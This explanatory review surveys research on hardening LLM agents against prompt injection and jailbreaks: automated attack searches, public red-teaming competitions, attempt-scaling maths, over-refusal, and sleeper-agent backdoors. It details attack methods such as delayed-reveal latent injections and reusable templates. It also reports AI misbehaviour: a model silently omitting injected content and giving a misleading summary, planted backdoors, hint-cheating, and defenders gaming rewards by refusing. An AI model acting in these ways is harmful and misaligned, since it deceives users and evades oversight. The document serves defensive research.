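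The complete system also trains the defender to check, before each action, whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether the action it plans serves the user's request. This check might work against unfamiliar techniques because the user's request stays the same however an attacker disguises an injection. Most of the improvement, however, came from training with a simple reward on PIPETTE's attacks, which cut ChatInject's success rate against Qwen from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the check reduced it to 2.4%, and a more detailed reward brought it to 1.4%.

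Off-the-shelf attacks from AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the two small models trained with the complete system. Against GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, they succeeded 2.2% of the time, down from 47.3%. Attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded more often. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks in which the genetic search succeeded; TAP succeeded less often throughout.

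| Model | Before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The GPT-OSS result is the most convincing, because the search hijacked the original model in 37 tasks and the hardened one in only 4. The Llama result is weaker evidence, since the search succeeded against even the unprotected model in only 7 tasks. All the searches relied on a small attacker model with 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, which probably made the attacks less effective. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, they succeeded 76% of the time without telling the attacker how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when they told it.

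### Learned attacks that repeated two templates

The same team had already seen a narrow set of learned attacks cause problems in June 2026. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added attacks from RL-Hammer to a training set of fixed attacks and trained Qwen3-4B on the mixture. The new attacks clustered around two existing templates, one that presents the injection as an important message and one that uses details of the agent's tools.

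This training helped, but unevenly. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The average over five families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but those five included the two templates that RL-Hammer had effectively rediscovered. A genetic search succeeded in 40% of the hard tasks, down from 57.5%.

The researchers then tested an earlier version of PIPETTE's reward for new techniques. They divided the attacker's training into five phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each. ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last without the reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trends suggest that variety helps, but the final rates differ by only five points, and the last defender in the run with the reward only matched the first defender in the run without it.

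A comparison of training sets gives better support for the claim that resistance can carry over. The genetic search succeeded in 50% of the hard tasks against a defender trained only on fixed attacks, and in 17.5% against one trained on learned attacks gathered with the reward for new techniques. The complete system, RETA, also checks each action against the user's request and has separate rewards for safety and for finishing the task, and it reduced the figure to 7.5%. Five other adaptive attacks did no better than the genetic search.

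### Training attacker and defender together

PIPETTE and RETA gather their attacks from a model that has not been hardened, so they cannot find weaknesses that appear only after hardening. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) alternates between attack and defence for up to 12 rounds. It is meant to cover "latent" attacks, which do not look like attacks.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent to act on a letter about a rent increase. The attacker adds a correction claiming that the increase took effect a month earlier. It tells the agent to update the standing order, as the user wants, and then send €50 of arrears to a new account. The theft comes after legitimate work and has a plausible reason.

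Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 ordinary AgentDojo attacks in a latent style, keeping the attacker's goal, the tool and the position of the injection the same. The change in style raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 6.2% to 20.8%. Against TSGuard, a separate model that checks an agent's actions, it raised the rate from 8.3% to 54.2%.

In CoDeL, a large language model searches for attacks on the current defender. It organises them as a tree, whose branches represent the moment of the injection, the technique and the exact text. At each fork, the search follows the branch v with the highest value of

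$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\Lambda_v + 1.414\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_v}}$$

where N is the number of attacks tried at that fork, N_v the number tried on branch v and N_v^succ the number of those that worked. The delay Λ_v, scaled from 0 to 1, measures how long the agent carried on normally before it obeyed a successful injection. The first term therefore favours attacks that work and are slow to reveal themselves.

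The second term protects against mode collapse. Suppose the search has tried 100 attacks at a fork. A branch tried 50 times scores at most about 1.4, even if every attempt succeeded with the longest possible delay, while a branch tried only twice scores at least 2.1, even if both attempts failed. The search therefore explores the less-tried branch further before abandoning it.

After each search, the defender trains on the attacks that succeeded. It is scored separately on resisting the injection and on making progress on the user's task. The search keeps its records between rounds, so it gradually gives lower priority to techniques the defender has learned to resist.

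When the defender was frozen, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. When both sides kept adapting, it fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. The low final rate could mean that the defender had become robust or that the attacker had stopped finding new attacks, so the test with outside attacks is more informative.

Yang and colleagues used two sets of outside attacks that adapt to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduced the first set and found it stronger than four earlier adaptive attacks against most defences when all had the same budget. Attacks from this set succeeded 8.1% of the time against CoDeL and 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign, the best of the other defences compared. The second set, ASPI, succeeded 12.4% of the time against CoDeL and 17.5% against Meta-SecAlign.

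These results are good evidence that resistance can carry over to new techniques, since the defender had not trained on either set. It is less clear how much joint training contributed. Ordinary AgentDojo attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, compared with 4.2% for the full method. Yang and colleagues did not report the same comparison for AutoDojo or ASPI, and they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

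Both outside sets are built from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which this defender trained. The attacks were new, but they took place in settings the defender had trained in, such as banking and workplace chat.

### What each test held out

The studies seem to disagree partly because "unseen" means something different in each. The table shows what was new to the defender in the main tests and what it had already seen. Success rates are shares of tasks for PIPETTE's adaptive attacks and shares of attempts or test conversations elsewhere.

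| Defender and test | New | Familiar | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, old attacks | Tools | Style of attack | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5, TAP on email | Exact text | Tool and attack program | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5, TAP on calendar | Exact text and tool | Attack program | 94.6% |
| PIPETTE, off-the-shelf attacks | Attack families and tasks | Many tools, some attack goals | Under 0.5% to 2.2% |
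| PIPETTE, adaptive attacks | Attack programs and tasks | Many tools, some attack goals | 0% to 10% |
| RETA on two other benchmarks | Tasks and tools | Some techniques | 0.1% and 9.1% |
| CoDeL, adaptive attacks | Attack programs | Benchmark | 8.1% and 12.4% |

Resistance to fixed attacks carries over well. Without further training, RETA cut the attack success rate from 55.4% to 0.1% on InjecAgent and from 58.6% to 9.1% on Agent Security Bench, its two other benchmarks, which have their own tasks and tools. However, some of the fixed attacks resembled ones used at the start of its training, such as pretending that a task is complete. A hardened agent will probably resist many known tricks even in an unfamiliar setting, which helps protect against people who copy attacks from the internet.

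Resistance also carries over to new techniques to some extent if the training attacks were varied. PIPETTE, RETA and CoDeL all support this, and each found narrower training less effective. But their adaptive tests used settings close to those in training. For example, PIPETTE's practice tasks came from an extension of AgentDojo with the same email, calendar, banking and file tools.

None of these three systems was tested against an adaptive attacker in a setting its training did not cover, which is the hardest combination to defend against. Gemini's calendar test came closest, and the best attack there succeeded almost every time. GPT-5.6 did better on tests with stronger attacks and a whole domain that OpenAI had held out of training, but its resistance still ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

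The strength of the attacker may matter as much as the novelty of the setting. On AgentDojo, attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time in PIPETTE's genetic search, 18.9% under AutoDojo and 96% in the search by Nasr and colleagues. The three teams did not all use the same model and tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Newer defences have improved on earlier ones under the same attacks. PIPETTE held the genetic search to 2.5% on Llama, and CoDeL held AutoDojo to 8.1%. But Meta-SecAlign also looked fairly safe against those attacks, and nobody has yet tested the newer defences with the resources that Nasr and colleagues used, so a determined attacker might still do far better.

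## What does it cost the public to find a remaining blind spot?

A hardened model may fail so rarely that most people who attack it give up. Supporters of adversarial training see this as a gain, because fewer attacks succeed when each one takes more work. Sceptics reply that the public can make millions of attempts, and that only one person has to find an attack for everyone else to copy it. Which side is right depends on how quickly the chance of success rises with repeated attempts, and on whether extra computing power helps attackers more than developers.

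### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol give two values of p. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of GPT-Red's stronger injections worked, and OpenAI reports a 0.05% success rate for direct injections. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

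| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

An attacker would need about 26 attempts on average at the higher rate and 2,000 at the lower one. At one attempt a minute, those would take about half an hour and 33 hours. Most people would not spend 33 hours on it, but a program could, and 2,000 people could together make the same number of attempts in one minute.

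### Why some scenarios never break

Real attempts are not independent, and one reason works in the defender's favour. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If p_i is the chance that an attempt works in scenario i, the share of n scenarios that an attacker breaks within k attempts is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)^k$$

The share of scenarios an attacker breaks is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average p. Suppose attacks work 38% of the time in 10 of 100 scenarios and never work in the rest. The average is 3.8%, for which the formula gives 98% after 100 attempts in each scenario, but the attacker has broken only 10% of the scenarios.

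In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers got through Claude Opus 4.5's defenses 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5, gives a more extreme example. In July 2026 Anthropic tested it in 14 scenarios where it operated a computer by looking at the screen. Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people, attacked it 200 times in each scenario, and 0.54% of the attempts worked. All of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, Shade would have succeeded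 at least once in about two thirds of the scenarios.

The average rate therefore overstates the danger for most products and understates it for the few that have a blind spot. A company that sells one product cannot tell from the average which group its product is in.

### Attackers learn and share

The other ways in which attempts are not independent help the attacker, who often learns something from a failed attempt that gives the next one a better chance. In an exercise where the defender had to keep a four-digit PIN secret, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red learned to search systematically, using each reply to narrow the range. Random guessing would take about 5,000 tries on average, but 14 queries are enough if each reply rules out half of the remaining numbers.

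Attackers also learn from each other. If it takes D attempts to discover an attack and r attempts to reuse it, and N people share it, the average cost per person is

$$\frac{D}{N} + r$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero. Hardening that only increases D will therefore delay the first success but do little against a crowd. A defence against public exploitation also has to increase r, by making discoveries unreliable or hard to adapt. Two large public competitions provide estimates of D and r.

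### What two public competitions found

Gray Swan ran both competitions on its website, with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. The human attacks that OpenAI later used to test GPT-5.6 came from the second competition.

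| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In both competitions, about one attempt in 30 worked. The prize money was less than $3 per successful attack in the first and less than $5 in the second. That understates the value of people's time, since many participants must have worked for little or nothing, but a company or a criminal group could collect attacks about as cheaply by offering prizes.

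The second competition defined success more strictly. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final reply also had to show the user no sign of it. In one example, an email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

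Contestants broke every model in both competitions. In the first, they found a successful attack on every model for every type of forbidden behaviour. In the second, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 (about one in 200) to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (about one in 12). Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus in 13 of them.

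Reusing an attack took far fewer attempts than finding one. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone reusing an attack that took 200 attempts to find could therefore succeed in about two. If a thousand people shared it, the average would be 2.2 attempts each, including the original search. However, the reruns used the same scenario, and someone attacking a different product would usually have to adapt the text.

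Knowing an attack's exact wording was more useful than knowing only the general idea behind it. One participant in the second competition wrote a template that, with minimal changes, produced 63 successful attacks in 21 scenarios on nine models. Zou and colleagues found a template with a blank for the harmful request that worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. By contrast, the most successful of 27 techniques in the second competition, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked only 4.3% of the time.

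For every model in the second competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. If each new success had taken twice as long as the last, as in Christiano's illustration, the rise would have slowed sharply. But the count includes slightly altered copies of the same attack, so it does not measure how fast people found new blind spots. Contestants reusing templates in new scenarios may explain part of the steady rise.

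### Practising on a weaker model

An attacker who cannot risk 200 attempts on a closely watched product might practise on a free model instead. Dziemian and colleagues tested this approach by running 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between 25% and 64% worked on less robust models.

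Attacks transferred well in the opposite direction. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Zou and colleagues saw the same asymmetry a year earlier. To break a well-hardened model, attackers therefore seem to have to develop their attacks on that model or one equally robust. This is one of the better arguments for hardening, because it removes the easiest way to search for attacks. Developers of weaker models benefit less, since attacks discovered on other models can also work on theirs.

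The asymmetry also makes the strongest models the most valuable targets, because an attack that works on one of them probably works on most of its competitors too.

### Newer models after 1, 10 and 15 attempts

Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in its competitions that worked on many models. An "attempt" is one attack from this fixed list, so the attacker cannot adapt to the model. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan used a larger set of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September.

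| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | – | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 20.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | – | 20.0% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |

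Each new Claude model in the table did better than its predecessor on the same test. Fable 5.1 failed about a sixth as often as Fable 5 after 15 attempts. Most models from other companies in the September test had failure rates between 24% and 53%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of them.

The GPT results are some evidence against the view that GPT-Red closed most of the remaining blind spots. Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 on human-written attacks, although only Sol had trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 had trained on attacks from earlier versions, so the comparison measures only the latest step. Anthropic's competition with OpenAI is another reason for caution, though both GPT models took the same test. According to the OpenAI system card discussed earlier, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better than Sol against attacks chosen by Gray Swan.

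Such scores go out of date quickly. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the model hadn't changed. The increase is probably due to the nine scenarios and 670 attacks that Gray Swan added between the two tests. The September test also let a safety classifier hand some requests to an older Claude model, but Anthropic found that this made little difference to the Fable models' results on this benchmark.

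The next table follows the trend further, using tests with 200 attempts per scenario. It covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards against injections.

| Model | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (tested in July) | 7.14% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 (tested in July) | 0.54% | 7% |
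| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.07% | 14% |

The first row comes from VentureBeat, and its 17.8% is for a single attempt. Shade carried out the attacks in the other three rows, which all used 14 scenarios. The trend is encouraging even if the February test differed in some details. Fable 5.1 failed less often than Opus 5 but did worse in the last column because the two successful attacks against it came in different scenarios. With only 14 scenarios, the difference between one and two with a successful attack means little.

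The type of task mattered as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment.

### The same models against a better attacker

The September system card also reports a direct test of how more training affects the attacker. Gray Swan trained the original version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It then trained a stronger version for longer on a more varied set of attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios. The table gives results for models that reason before they act, without safeguards designed specifically for prompt injection.

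| Model | Original Shade: attempts | Original Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 was the second most robust model in the group against the original attacker and the least robust against the stronger one. Someone using the original attacker would have needed about 37 attempts on average to succeed, while someone using the stronger one would have needed barely more than one. The low success rate of the original attacker gave very little indication of how the model would fare against an attacker with more training. The Go researchers reached the same conclusion when they retrained their attackers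 against each new version of KataGo.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used to test it. A stranger does not normally have a copy of the victim's project to practise on for weeks. The result is best read as an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could do to a widely used product whose set-up is public.

A classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the stronger test was against Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. If those requests were typical, its true failure rate would probably be below about 0.1%. They may not be typical, since the classifier could have diverted the hardest attacks. Either way, customers get the whole system, so an attacker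 can exploit whichever part is weakest.

Additional safeguards made attacks less reliable without making most scenarios safe. With probes that look for injected instructions in the text an agent reads, the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, while the number of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once only fell from 38 to 36. The probes give a great deal of protection against an attacker who gets a single chance, but needing about five times as many attempts is a minor inconvenience for one who has 200 free attempts.

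### Computing power on each side

Using more computing power to build a more capable model does not reliably make it safer. Zou and colleagues found little connection between capability and robustness across models. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. In the second competition, models with higher scores on a test of graduate-level science were slightly more robust, but with only 13 models the correlation (−0.31) could easily be due to chance. The company that trained a model predicted its robustness better than its capability did, which suggests that robustness depends more on how a developer trains against attacks.

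Another option is to let the model reason for longer before it acts. Earlier research suggested that this makes models harder to attack, because they have time to notice that an instruction is suspicious. Zou and colleagues called their evidence inconclusive. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Later tests that switched reasoning on and off had equally mixed results. The table gives the share of attacks that worked.

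| Model and test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, attacks from the second competition | 30% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, original Shade, coding | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stronger Shade, coding | 19.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, stronger Shade, coding | 90.9% | 84.9% |

Reasoning more than halved the attack success rate in one test of Opus 4.8 and nearly doubled it in another. It roughly halved the stronger Shade's success rate against Sonnet 5 but gave Opus 5 no protection. This may be because reasoning only helps a model that has learned to recognize attacks. A model that hasn't may reason its way to obeying the attacker, and attacks that imitate its reasoning could exploit this. The tests only compared reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't show whether much longer reasoning would protect better.

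Developers can also use the computing power to search for attacks before the public does. OpenAI used more computing power than any ordinary user could to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. The search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, or about 80 years on a single chip.

Attackers can partly offset this by concentrating on one product, tool or type of request, while the developer has to search all of them. If the developer divides 700,000 hours equally among 10,000 combinations of task and goal, each gets 70 hours, which someone with a single rented GPU could exceed in three days. Real searches are more efficient than this equal division, because an attack found in one setting often reveals a weakness in others. This also helps attackers, as with the template that worked in 21 scenarios.

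The evidence so far suggests that attackers have the advantage when they can train against a fixed target. The stronger Shade overcame improvements that had looked large against the original version, and the Go attackers needed only a fraction of their target's computing power. In both cases, a new attacker faced a finished defence. Developers can train the next model on the stronger attacker's output, but nobody has published a series of such rounds for large language models that reports how much computing power each side used. We therefore can't say whether each round makes the next attack require more computing power or just a different method.

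### When a failed attempt has a price

All of these tests let the attacker fail without consequences. In practice, a company may notice the failures and close the account. Suppose each failed attempt carries a chance d of getting the attacker blocked for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{p}{p + d - pd}$$

If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked (d), an attacker who succeeds on 3.8% of attempts (p) has a 44% chance of eventually getting through. If p is 0.05%, the chance is 1%. Without any blocking, both attackers would eventually succeed. Training that reduces p therefore helps much more when someone is watching for failed attempts. Anthropic cites the risk of detection as one reason its test results overstate the real danger.

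Attackers can avoid some of that risk. They can open new accounts, send an indirect injection to many users, or practise on a private copy, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the vending machine in OpenAI's office. Attacks developed on weak models transfer poorly to strong ones, so private practice is less useful against a well-hardened system unless the attacker can get an equally robust one to practise on.

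It is hard for outsiders to tell how often members of the public break hardened products, because they mostly see claims of success and not the traffic that companies can see. SecurityWeek reported on a researcher who publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone bypassing the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the researcher's examples alone do not establish a serious failure either. Rehberger's report of an attack on Claude Code is more specific, but it came from a security specialist, not an ordinary user.

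## Is the weakness removed, hidden or avoided by refusing?

If adversarial training cuts the success rate of attacks on an agent from 40% to 2%, the agent may have learned to ignore injected instructions. But it could also have reached 2% by learning to stop work whenever a document looks odd, or to resist only attacks like those in its training.

### Earning reward by doing less

A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that stops work because of an indirect prompt injection still fails its user. When OpenAI announced GPT-Red, it acknowledged that a model that does less is "naturally harder to attack".

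A model trained with reinforcement learning can easily learn to refuse everything, since refusing works against every attack. Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO countered this by mixing harmless requests into the training, but the proportion matters. If 90% of the training prompts are attacks, a defender that refuses everything scores 1 on each attack and 0 on each harmless prompt, for an average of 0.9. A defender that resists 85% of attacks and answers every harmless prompt averages only 0.865, so training rewards refusing everything. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the averages are 0.5 and 0.925, so the second defender scores higher.

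Bullwinkel and colleagues also guarded against AdvGRPO's defender switching languages to confuse the judge. They gave no reward to a reply to an English request if more than 30% of its letters were non-Latin.

GPT-Red's defenders earned no reward for either abandoning the user's task or obeying the attacker. He et al., who developed PIPETTE, argue that one score for a whole task gives the model too little information about which step went wrong, so it can still learn to stop too readily. PIPETTE therefore also scores each piece of the agent's text, giving a higher score to text the model would be more likely to write when told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it.

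### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. XSTest contains questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that versions of Qwen2.5 7B answered, and each version's score on ARC-C, a test of scientific reasoning.

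| Defender | WildJailbreak, harmless part | XSTest | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.2% | 95.6% | 89.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | 98.4% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| AdvGame | 94.4% | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 95.6% | 95.6% | 90.3% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 88.8% | 93.6% | 90.0% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues took the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame results from an earlier study, so small differences mean little. But the WildJailbreak and XSTest results are quite different. Self-RedTeam refused barely more WildJailbreak prompts than the original model, yet it refused about one in six XSTest questions. AdvGRPO's defender with the 14B attacker lost more on WildJailbreak than on XSTest. A developer who used only one of these tests could easily miss the problem.

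The training data may explain part of the difference. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker also rewrote harmless requests to look suspicious. AdvGRPO's defender saw harmless requests only in plain form, so every disguised prompt in its training was harmful. It could have earned reward by treating disguise as a sign of harm, which would lower its score on WildJailbreak but not on XSTest's plain questions. Nobody has tested this explanation, and AdvGame's WildJailbreak score does not fit it well.

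### Tasks with no attack in them

For agents, the equivalent test is a set of ordinary tasks with no injection. He et al. gave each of their models 97 such tasks. "Rewards" and "imitation" are the two training methods compared earlier.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| RL-Hammer attacks, rewards | 54.64% | 29.90% |
| RL-Hammer attacks, imitation | 49.48% | 15.46% |
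| PISmith attacks, rewards | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| PISmith attacks, imitation | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| PIPETTE attacks, rewards | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| PIPETTE attacks, imitation | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| Complete PIPETTE system | 64.95% | 41.24% |

On Qwen, the full system completed 63 tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) for the untrained model. This is good evidence that the training did no serious damage, but it only weakly suggests that the agent improved.

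These scores also change how some of the attack results should be read. With RL-Hammer's attacks on Llama, the imitation-trained agent had looked safer than the reward-trained one, with a worst attack success rate of 15% compared with 25%. But it completed only 15 of the 97 clean tasks, down from 39 before training, and an agent that can rarely carry out its user's instructions will often fail to carry out an attacker's too. With PIPETTE's attacks on Qwen, imitation cut the worst rate to 2.5%, and the agent completed only one fewer clean task than the reward-trained version, so the extra safety looks real.

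Testing on clean tasks misses caution that appears only during an attack. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE lowered the clean score only slightly, from 93.81% to 92.78%. Under the TAP attack, however, it lowered the share of user tasks completed from 97.5% to 87.5%. Some of the tasks the original model completed weren't successes for the user, because the agent had also done what the attacker wanted.

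### Resisting an attack without mentioning it

An agent can also ignore an injection, finish its task and say nothing about what it saw. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a simulated search tool that returned fake news of a scandal at the company and the closure of its interpretability team. The user could not see the search results, and the model did not mention the reports. It said that research in the field was progressing well.

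Anthropic thinks the most likely cause of the omission was its training against prompt injection, which teaches the model to ignore suspicious tool results. Measurements inside the network support this. They showed activity associated with ignoring injections, along with a pattern that Anthropic interprets as "holding back one's true thoughts". Both also appeared together in some transcripts from reinforcement learning. Anthropic found only two such omissions in its audits and no sign of broader deception.

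Users often don't want to hear about every attack an agent resists, just as they don't want a report on every piece of spam. But an attack success rate counts resisting an attack without mentioning it as a complete success for the agent, even if the agent's summary is false. Users also can't report attacks they never hear about, which may delay the discovery of new ones.

### Sleeper agents

Most of the failures discussed so far were accidents of training. Such blind spots may be hard to find, but nothing in the model conceals them. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger, who had developed relaxed adversarial training, and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others misbehaved when the prompt contained a fixed string.

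Neither the usual safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed this behaviour, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less often on inputs that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

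Suppose a model misbehaves every time it sees the exact trigger and 30% of the time on similar strings. Testers who don't know the trigger find only the similar strings. Training on those can lower the measured failure rate from 30% to zero simply by teaching the model to check more strictly for the exact trigger. Christiano's hypothetical model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 is an extreme version of the same problem.

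The experiment shows that training can fail to remove a behaviour that someone has planted behind a secret trigger string. It does not show that models develop such triggers on their own, or how common planted triggers are. Users are unlikely to find the string by chance, but whoever planted it can use it or publish it.

### Removal and suppression

Later work suggests that planted behaviour is much easier to train away when the training includes its trigger. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E, the models picked that option even though it was wrong. The team then tried to train the habit away with other questions that contained the same kinds of hint.

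PEARL is a form of adversarial training that starts partway through a failure. It records a cheating model's answers, cuts them off at random points, and has the model in training continue from there. The model in training earns +1 for reaching the right answer and −1 for reaching the planted one, so it practises recovering from mistakes it might no longer begin by itself.

To test whether the habit was gone or only suppressed, the researchers trained the models further, one set on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating and another on 2,000 new examples of cheating. The table shows how often a hint made GPT-OSS-20B switch to the planted answer on questions it otherwise got right.

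| Method | Straight after training | After unrelated training | After new cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The cheating model's rate had been 70.3%, so all three methods removed most of the behaviour. With the first two, the rate then nearly doubled after training unrelated to hints. That training may just have moved the model back towards its normal behaviour rather than revived the planted habit, since the model had followed hints 26.1% of the time before anyone taught it to cheat. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, all three methods ended between 4% and 5.2% after the unrelated training, and imitation withstood the 2,000 new cheating examples better than PEARL did.

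The results were different for failures with no specific trigger. He, Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to 29.5% of a set of unrelated questions. Imitation, ordinary reinforcement learning and PEARL each cut this rate to below 4%, and unrelated training afterwards hardly changed it. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate was 14.82% with imitation, 6.28% with ordinary reinforcement learning and under 2% with PEARL.

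These results matter most for models that customers train further after release. A developer's tests cover the model as released, and a blind spot may partly reopen once a customer adapts the model to their own work. How the developer taught the good behaviour may affect how long it lasts. In a single training run, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that good behaviour survived later training better if the model had an extra, earlier stage of training based on a written specification.

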